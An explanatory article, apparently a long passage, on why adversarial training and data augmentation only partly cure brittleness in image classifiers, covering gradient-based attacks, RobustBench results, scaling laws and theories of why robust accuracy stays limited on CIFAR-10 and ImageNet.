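# Why adversarial training and data augmentation only partly cure brittleness in neural networks

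## What brittleness is, and the two remedies

A neural network is brittle when it is highly accurate on familiar inputs but fails on changed inputs that people still recognise. For example, image-recognition networks that correctly identify an upright school bus mostly fail when the bus lies on its side, as it might after a road accident. One 2018 study put the average failure rate for rotated buses at 97 percent, according to *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*, teaching slides from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln based on C. Q. Choi's 2021 article in IEEE Spectrum.

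In the slide on brittleness, Anh Nguyen, a computer scientist at Auburn University who worked on the 2018 study, says that an AI often "can only recognize a pattern it has seen before" and that a new pattern easily fools it. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, suggests exposing networks to as many confounding "adversarial" examples as possible. He cautions that rare "black swan" events may still defeat the networks, though he notes that people find such events hard too.

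Both usual remedies follow Hendrycks's suggestion by adding altered inputs to training. Adversarial training adds the most damaging alterations a search can find. Data augmentation adds random or hand-made ones. Why either might work or fall short depends on what training does.

### Training, testing and the training distribution

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier has many parameters, values that training adjusts using labelled examples. Many experiments on image classifiers use ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its most popular version has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

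The loss measures the network's error during training. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives "school bus" a probability of 90 percent on a picture of a school bus, the loss is about 0.1. At 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6.

The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. In each of many thousands of training steps, the program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels, to find which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest.

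To check the result, researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. The split between training and test examples is usually random, so both sets are samples from one population, the training distribution. High clean accuracy is therefore good evidence that the network has done more than memorise its training examples, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle out-of-distribution inputs. These are inputs of a kind that is absent or very rare in the training distribution.

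Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the gap with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing once the arrangement no longer held, because it had learned the shapes' positions and ignored their appearance. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set with the same arrangement can't show which of these rules the network learned, however large the set is.

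The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. More data of the same sort would not necessarily have helped, since such systematic biases persist in very large datasets.

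One response is to build test sets that deliberately depart from the usual settings. Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* (2019) describes ObjectNet, a set of about 50,000 images for which crowdsourced workers photographed 313 household objects from many angles and against varied backgrounds. A picture might show a kettle in a bathroom, for example, which people can interpret instantly.

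Not every failure on an unfamiliar input is brittleness. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fish, which has no correct answer available, unlike the classifier shown an overturned bus. CSET also expects a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs to work on colour ones, but warns that people cannot always intuit which changes will make an input meaningfully different for a model. This is a problem for both remedies, because people have to choose the alterations.

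### Kinds of change, and the right response to them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct label stays the same. Predictive Analytics World recounts the best-known case, in which a team led by Ian Goodfellow added a small amount of carefully calculated noise to a photograph that a network had correctly identified as a panda. People could not see any difference, but the network confidently labelled the altered picture a gibbon.

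Accounts differ on how far this threatens systems in use. An account in Predictive Analytics World says that worries about doctored stop signs and crashing cars never came true outside the laboratory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers read stop signs as speed limits. The two accounts are compatible if these cases were demonstrations rather than real attacks. The panda example matters to the study of brittleness even if nobody ever attacks a system in use. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take failures on imperceptible changes as a sign that models are not learning the underlying concepts robustly.

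A corruption is damage to an input that isn't designed to fool the network, such as fog in a photograph of a street. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) assembled fifteen everyday types, including snow, motion blur, low-light noise and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They measure a classifier's average performance on corruptions, and contrast this with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case among small changes to the input. Worst-case performance is usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within a stated set of alterations. A better attack can only lower this figure.

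A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks misclassify cows on beaches, and that a network may label a lush hillside without any animals "a herd of grazing sheep". The cow on the beach is a confounding example, which can be an unaltered photograph in which the shortcut is missing or points to the wrong label.

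Hendrycks's phrase "confounding 'adversarial' examples" thus covers two rather different kinds of image. Goodfellow's panda keeps its whole scene, with a calculated pattern of tiny changes added. The cow on the beach lacks the usual grass and has no such pattern. There is no obvious reason why training on one kind should help much with the other.

A classifier is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed. For example, a cat that moves slightly to the left in the frame is still a cat, so the label should not change. In symbols, *f(gx) = f(x)* for every transformation *g* in some set *G*, where *gx* is the transformed picture. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) gives a way to make a network exactly invariant when the transformations form a group, meaning that any two of them combine into another member of the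 set and each has an inverse. For quarter-turns, we can run the network on all four orientations of a picture and average the outputs. Turning the picture only changes the order of the four orientations, so the average stays the same, though it may still be wrong.

Equivariance is the related property that a network's internal representation changes predictably when the input is transformed. If *h(x)* is the representation of an input *x*, and *g* is a transformation, then *h(gx) = T(g)h(x)*, where *T(g)* is a known operation that depends only on *g*. Convolutional networks, for many years the standard design for images, apply the same small filters at every position, so when the cat moves left, the pattern of filter responses moves left too. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) note in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that this equivariance is only approximate and that it covers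 shifts but not rotations. A standard convolutional network therefore has to learn from examples any ability to handle rotated objects, such as a bus on its side.

An equivariant representation can retain the angle of rotation, which an invariant output discards. Mental rotation, in which people imagine turning an object to judge whether two views show the same one, seems to require an equivariant representation.

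### The size of a change

A digital image is a long list of numbers, and an alteration, written δ, is a list of the same length added to it. To specify which alterations an attacker may use, researchers need to measure the size of δ, and they usually do so in one of two ways.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, *max |δᵢ|*. The L2 norm is the overall size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, *√(Σ δᵢ²)*.

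The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same alterations in opposite orders. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 1, consists of 150,528 numbers. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.03, the L-infinity norm of the change is only 0.03, but the L2 norm is about 11.6. If the attacker instead turns one black pixel white, the L-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible, but the L2 norm is only about 1.7. Changing one pixel can be enough to fool a network. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln slides mention a one-pixel edit that made a network classify a horse as a frog.

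A perturbation set is the set of alterations that an attacker may make to each input, or that a training method covers. It is often a "ball", which contains all alterations whose norm is below some limit ε. When ε is small, the ball contains a great many invisible changes but hardly any that people meet in daily life. A person barely notices when a photograph is turned by a few degrees, but the turn moves every edge onto different pixels, so the result is usually far from the original in both norms, and the overturned bus is even further.

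### Three training objectives

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses one notation for ordinary training and both remedies, which makes them easy to compare. Let *x* be an input, *y* its label, *θ* the parameters and *L* the loss. In each case, the goal of training is to find the *θ* that minimizes the quantity in the right-hand column.

| Method | Quantity to minimise |
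|---|---|
| Ordinary training | average over examples (x, y) of L(θ, x, y) |
| Data augmentation | average over examples (x, y) of [ average over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |
| Adversarial training | average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |

Here *S* is the perturbation set. Augmentation draws random alterations from a probability distribution that the researcher fixes in advance. For rotations and similar transformations, *gx* replaces *x + δ* and nothing else changes.

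Suppose, with invented numbers, that one photograph can be altered in 100 ways. The network handles the original and 99 of the altered copies well, with a loss of 0.1 each, but fails badly on the last copy, with a loss of 5. Ordinary training uses the loss on the original, 0.1. Augmentation uses the average over the altered copies, about 0.15, so fixing the one bad case would lower it only slightly. Adversarial training uses the worst loss, 5. Robey and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples tend to occupy regions of very small volume, which would explain why random alterations seldom hit them. They also propose a compromise that ignores a chosen fraction of the worst alterations. If that fraction is one percent, the loss in this example drops back to 0.1.

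In practice, augmentation adds almost no computation to training. At each step the program picks a random alteration for every example in the batch and then takes the usual gradient step, and Chen and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to minimising the averaged loss. Adversarial training is harder because each step must first search *S* for the alteration with the highest loss and then adjust the parameters. Mądry and colleagues describe the search as an attack on the network and the adjustment as the defence. Their formulation offers a guarantee that augmentation lacks, because if the worst-case loss is close to zero, then by definition no alteration in *S* fools the network. However, the guarantee holds only if the search has found the true worst case, and it doesn't cover alterations outside *S*.

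Both remedies require a person to choose the alterations before training starts, and both assume that the alterations leave the label correct. Mądry and colleagues want *S*, the set of allowed alterations, to capture which images look alike to people, but they use the L-infinity ball and leave fuller notions of similarity to future work. An alteration can also make the original label unsuitable. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and thick enough fog leaves nothing to recognise. Some methods adjust the label by rule instead of keeping it, such as one that blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion.

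The theory of Chen and colleagues assumes that a transformation preserves labels and also leaves the whole population of images looking roughly the same, so that a sideways bird is about as common as an upright one. Where the second assumption holds only approximately, they find that averaging over transformations makes the result depend less on the particular training sample but introduces a bias, so augmentation may not help. Photographs of buses clearly violate this assumption. Someone who adds overturned buses to the training set deliberately departs from the training distribution, in the hope of covering cases it lacks.

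Whether the hope is reasonable depends on what the network learns from the added examples. It may not learn to handle even the alterations in the chosen set, particularly when a search picks the worst of them. It may also fail on a kind of damage or an attack that nobody thought to include. And if its training data showed buses at every angle but tractors only upright, it may not recognise a tractor on its side.

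## Adversarial training, and the errors it leaves on attacks it trained for

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool, but many errors remain even on the kind of attack the network trained against. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. An attacker is usually allowed to change each number by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3 percent (an L-infinity ball). Under a strong attack within this limit, an ordinary network gets none of the test photographs right, while the best adversarially trained network in the main public table gets about 74 percent right.

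### Why small changes can fool a network

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced the panda example, explains adversarial examples using only multiplication and addition. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "gibbon" if the total is high enough. An attacker who wants that answer and can change each input by at most ε should raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that each change increases the total.

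Suppose a weighted sum has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each input by 0.01. Each change moves the sum by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so if the attacker chooses the changes to all move the sum in the same direction, it moves by 10. If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical movement then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the sum moves by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The aligned changes therefore move the sum about a hundred times as far, even though each input changes by the same amount in both cases.

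Changing each of *n* inputs by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the weighted sum by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. Random changes of the same size shift it by roughly *εm√n*. The attacker's advantage is therefore about √*n*, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and almost 400 for a typical ImageNet input. A change can be invisible and still matter because its L-infinity norm stays at *ε* however many pixels there are, while its effect on the output grows with the number of pixels.

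A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss for the pixels plays the same role. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes this gradient once and moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

*δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))*

For a simple linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst alteration in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. Their ε was large, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read digits altered by that much. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

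The method took little enough computation to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues equally weighted the loss on the original digits and the loss on freshly attacked copies, and the error rate under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, averaging 81.4 percent confidence when an attack fooled it.

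Many real networks are piecewise linear, which means the space of possible inputs divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its attacked copy lie in different regions, and that moving in the attack direction crosses region boundaries more often than moving in a random direction. If the linear explanation were strictly right, the picture and its attacked copy would lie in the same region.

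The strict version of the explanation is therefore wrong, but its central point still holds. Thousands of small changes can add up as long as the network keeps responding in roughly the same direction, even if the response bends. Because of the bends, a gradient computed at the original picture becomes less accurate further away, so a stronger attack takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one.

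### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Mądry and colleagues (2017) built adversarial training around an attack of this kind, projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the settings behind the leading CIFAR-10 results. For each batch of training images, the program works as follows:

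1. It adds a random alteration within the limit of 8/255 to each image.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, and moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It projects the result back into the perturbation set, so any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original returns to the limit.
4. It repeats the gradient step and the projection until it has taken ten steps.
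5. It holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on them.

On the 0-to-255 scale for pixel values, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. Suppose a value is originally 100, the random start puts it at 105, and increasing it raises the loss. The first step moves it to 107. The second would move it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed too, the next step moves it down to 106.

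The program must repeat the search for every batch, since each weight update changes which alterations do the most damage. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Even then, the search may miss the worst alteration. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) note in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that gradient methods can find it only approximately unless the loss is a concave function of the image, shaped roughly like a single dome. A neural network's loss has many peaks, and a search that starts near the photograph may end at a low one.

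Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also study a version of the problem that penalizes the attacker for how far it moves an input, instead of setting a fixed limit. In one example, separate searches from two starting points ended on different peaks of the loss, and swapping the two destinations would have done the same damage with less total movement. They report that methods designed to avoid this unnecessary movement beat standard adversarial training on image classification, though they were not trying to set a record. If that result holds more widely, some of the remaining errors come from weak attacks during training.

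### Why early defences were overrated

Training against a weak attack produces a less robust network, and testing with one can overstate a network's robustness, because the attack may fail even though a harmful alteration exists. Many early defences made the gradient useless to attacks without making the network's answers any more stable. For example, if a defence first rounds every pixel value, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to change the image.

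*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks, designed to get around this effect, defeated six of those defences completely and the seventh partly.

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore assembled AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, so a tester can't weaken them by choosing a bad one. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth uses no gradients. It tries random square patches of altered pixels and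 keeps those that push the network towards a wrong answer. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed, often by more than ten percentage points.

This work led to a public leaderboard called RobustBench. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that the rules exclude defences whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that run their own optimisation for each input. These features tend to obstruct gradient attacks without removing many errors. The site also accepts attacks tailored to a particular defence, and the aim is to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

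Croce and colleagues' tutorial shows that measured robustness depends on the attack used. On the same 50 test images, one network had a robust accuracy of 58 percent under plain projected gradient descent and 52 percent under a reduced version of AutoAttack.

An early edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes four defences with a clean accuracy of 89 to 94 percent but a robust accuracy between 0 and 1.35 percent. Mądry and colleagues' method held up well. Its robust accuracy was 45.8 percent under their own 20-step attack and 44.04 percent on the leaderboard.

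*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier complaints that AutoAttack's alterations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. It also reports that nearly all networks without adversarial training fall below 10 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, which makes the attack useless for comparing them. These are good reasons not to treat AutoAttack as a model of a real attacker, but its robust accuracy figures are not too pessimistic, because every alteration it counts lies within the stated perturbation set and fools the network.

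### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The later gains on CIFAR-10 came from changes to the loss, larger networks and, above all, more images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled photographs from the web and used another network to guess their labels. Gowal and colleagues (2020) did the same with a much larger network. Wang and colleagues (2023) used images generated by a diffusion model, and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) took this approach further. The table gives RobustBench's figures for attacks of up to 8/255 (Zhang and colleagues used a slightly smaller limit).

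| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | artificial | 93.25% | 70.69% |
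| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | artificial | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress in this table seems to have stopped. In May 2026, Croce and colleagues' RobustBench list of downloadable CIFAR-10 models had no entry newer than 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still at the top. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28 percent for a modified network called MeanSparse, which would challenge that ranking, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10 percent. The lower figure may come from a stronger attack, since RobustBench's policy is to list the lowest accuracy found.

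For the top result, Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million distinct artificial images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 real ones in the CIFAR-10 training set. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a great deal for sorting tiny images into ten categories.

On ImageNet, researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four strong networks on a sample of 1,000 images. The weakest, a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million parameters, had a clean accuracy of 71.0 percent and a robust accuracy of 42.2 percent. The best, a Swin-L with 196.5 million parameters, reached 79.7 and 62.3 percent. The larger networks were also trained longer and with stronger data augmentation, so size alone may not account for the difference. Even the Swin-L got more than a third of the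 images wrong under attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 1.6 percent of its range.

### How far scale can take it

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on artificial datasets of up to 100 million images and of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

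*L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E*

Here *L* is the loss on test images (a mixture of clean and attacked loss), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, though *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the artificial images are. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset.

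The formula implied that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters on the same computing budget as Wang and colleagues' network, which has 267 million. The smaller network had a robust accuracy of 71.59 percent, almost a percentage point higher than the larger one. They also found that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the artificial images are good.

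In the long run, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with perfectly realistic artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. This extrapolates from the largest training run by a factor of nearly a billion, so the exact figures are very uncertain. It also assumes that training methods stay the same. Still, the forecast suggests that scaling up current methods will not be enough to solve the problem.

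A ceiling of 90 percent is odd if attacks never change an image's correct label. To find out why it arises, three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack, and they often failed too. If we assume that they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 also classified the images, and its accuracy under the same assumption is 85.31 percent.

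Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges, or one confident human, gave the original label. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the humans gave the same wrong answer. In pictures this small, a change of 3 percent per value is sometimes enough to make one object look like another, such as a horse like some other animal.

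Attacks on robust networks may be especially likely to change what people see. *Adversarial Examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo on ImageNet photographs. They adversarially trained classifiers, attacked them with changes of L2 size up to 30 (two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130), and showed the results to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The attacks changed what people reported seeing, but random changes of the same size had no effect.

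The invalid images account for only part of the gap. Without them, the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46 percent. The other 1,902 errors, on 19 percent of the whole test set, are genuine brittleness, since the judges could still identify the object. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all on the research team, and the attack targeted the network. An attack that targeted human vision directly might lower their scores.

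More recently, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the pictures generated using it, while a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other people about 86 percent of the time.

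The average in the first result had to be 50 percent, because whenever two networks give different answers and a person has to pick one of them, exactly one network agrees with the person. The experiment could only show whether some networks agreed with people more often than others, and the differences were small. In a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues showed the same pictures to 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make them. These networks agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. So even networks with high robust accuracy seem to draw the boundaries between categories in different places than people do.

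### Why errors remain

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for the errors that remain after adversarial training. Some rest on mathematical proofs about data much simpler than photographs.

Part of the problem is that networks overfit, learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Very long runs of ordinary training rarely harm test accuracy much. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through and then declines, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. The effect appeared on several datasets, including ImageNet, and with both L-infinity and L2 attacks.

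Rice and colleagues stopped training at the peak. This matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods published since Mądry and colleagues' paper. The leaderboard is consistent with this, as the early-stopped network has a robust accuracy of 53.42 percent, against 53.08 percent for TRADES, although it is also a larger network. Rice and colleagues showed experimentally that networks learn to resist attacks on the training images much better than attacks on new ones, but they did not explain why.

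One possible reason is that robustness takes more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for an artificial problem in which the inputs of each class form a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions. With suitable settings, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly in proportion to √*d*, whatever the learning method. The extra data isn't needed in a second artificial problem, where the inputs are nearly black-and-white patterns and a classifier can round away small alterations.

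Three networks on RobustBench allow a rough test on real photographs, because they come from the same group and share an architecture with 267 million parameters. Gowal and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 57.14 percent when trained without extra images, and 65.87 percent when trained with extra photographs from the web. In a follow-up, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), they used artificial images from generators trained only on the original training set, and reached 66.10 percent.

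Extra images help, but the third result doesn't fit neatly with the theory. The proof by Schmidt and colleagues concerns how much information the examples contain, and a generator trained on 50,000 photographs can't add information about the world. Its images still helped, which implies that earlier methods made poor use of the photographs they had. Those methods were at least partly short of training examples rather than information.

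The networks may be too small. According to Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), a model needs roughly *n* parameters to fit *n* training examples, but roughly *n* × *d* to fit them smoothly, where *d* is the dimension of the input. A smooth fit means that small changes to an input can't cause large changes to the output. The proof applies to a wide range of model families and data distributions, but it assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model's training error is below the noise level.

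Bubeck and Sellke prove that a model with fewer than roughly *n* × *d* parameters can't be smooth, but they don't prove that a larger one will be. For the original CIFAR-10 training set, *n* × *d* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Several networks on the leaderboard are larger than that and still fail on more than a quarter of the images. If we count 300 million artificial images as the training set, *n* × *d* is nearly a trillion, thousands of times the number of parameters in any of these networks. But photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the true requirement may be much lower. Size does not seem to be the main obstacle on current budgets. The best practical evidence is that Bartoldson and colleagues' network with 79 million parameters beat one with 267 million.

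Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation for brittleness in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, even on new images, but that people don't notice and a small alteration can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, so the network learns these too.

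The main experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* used a training set of slightly altered photographs. A photograph of a bird, for example, was altered so that a network classified it as a bicycle, and was then labelled "bicycle". To a human, nearly all the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still did well on normal, correctly labelled test photographs. It could have learned to recognise bicycles only from the faint patterns that the attack had added, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of bicycles.

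This is strong evidence about ordinary networks, and it comes from real images, though the accompanying theory covers only a simple problem with two clouds of points. It also explains why the same adversarial example often fools several networks, since they have all learned the same faint patterns. It explains less about the errors that remain after adversarial training, which is supposed to stop a network from relying on such patterns. Either the networks still use some of them, or they have not learned enough of the more robust ones.

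If faint patterns are useful, giving them up should reduce accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where this loss is unavoidable. One feature of each input matches the label 95 percent of the time, and small alterations can't flip it. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. Together they predict it almost perfectly, but an attacker can shift them all enough to make them predict the wrong label.

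A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature gets 95 percent right, with or without an attack. Any classifier that does better on clean inputs has to rely on the faint features, which the attack makes misleading. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error is *δ* and the sturdy feature is right with probability *p*, accuracy under attack is at most *δp* / (1 − *p*). With *p* at 95 percent, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on clean inputs can't exceed 19 percent under attack.

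Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, gave a different example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They divided a line into alternating stripes of two classes, each stripe no wider than the largest change the attacker may make. A perfectly accurate classifier then has no robustness, because the attacker can push any point into a neighbouring stripe. But the push also changes the correct label, so the classifier's changed answer is not a sign of brittleness.

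Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, replied that standard image datasets don't look like this. In CIFAR-10, photographs from different classes are more than twice the attacker's limit apart, so a classifier could in principle be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed, for a simple linear model, that training on altered examples can raise the clean error even when a perfect solution exists, because there are too few data. On this view, the trade-off comes from current methods and datasets.

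The invalid images complicate Yang and colleagues' reply, because their measurements cover only photographs in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people assign some images altered within the limit to a different class. A classifier that kept the original label on all of these altered images would be perfectly robust by the official definition, but human judges would consider those labels wrong.

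Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 184 robust networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, the difference was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when counting only exact architecture matches. Two of the 184 robust networks were slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

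The loss of clean accuracy is real, but it hasn't stayed in fixed proportion to the gain in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network beat Mądry and colleagues' by 6.5 points in clean accuracy and by almost 30 in robust accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' original experiments, adversarial training even reduced the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. The proofs show that clean and robust accuracy can conflict for some kinds of data, but no one has proved that photographs are among them.

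The most recent explanation concerns how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. Most of these images look like static to people, and the images they would call a cat are a tiny, thin part of the space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the number of dimensions in which the images in a class vary. They got about 20 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. One of their measures gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to the class.

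If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to some part of it. Salvatore and colleagues derived this relationship for a toy case in which the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, the average squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. Among the 18 networks they examined, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension. Even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than real photographs do.

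This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. To sample a network's "cat" region, Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with high confidence. If the network is easy to fool, the search can stop almost at once, leaving samples nearly as varied as the static. So the measured dimension is partly another measure of how easily small changes fool the network. A better test would reduce the dimension directly during training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

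## Attacks outside the set trained for

The robust accuracies given so far measure performance against the kind of attack used in training, but an attacker can choose another kind. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot or rotates the whole image by 20 degrees. In most experiments the protection carries over to other kinds of attack only partly, and in some not at all.

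### Why protection is specific

Suppose each input is a list of 10,001 numbers, and a linear model classifies it as "yes" if the weighted sum of those numbers is positive. Model A gives the first number a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Model B gives the first number a weight of 0 and each of the other 10,000 a weight of 0.01. In a typical "yes" example, the first number is 1 and the others are 0.01 each, so the weighted sum is 1 in both models.

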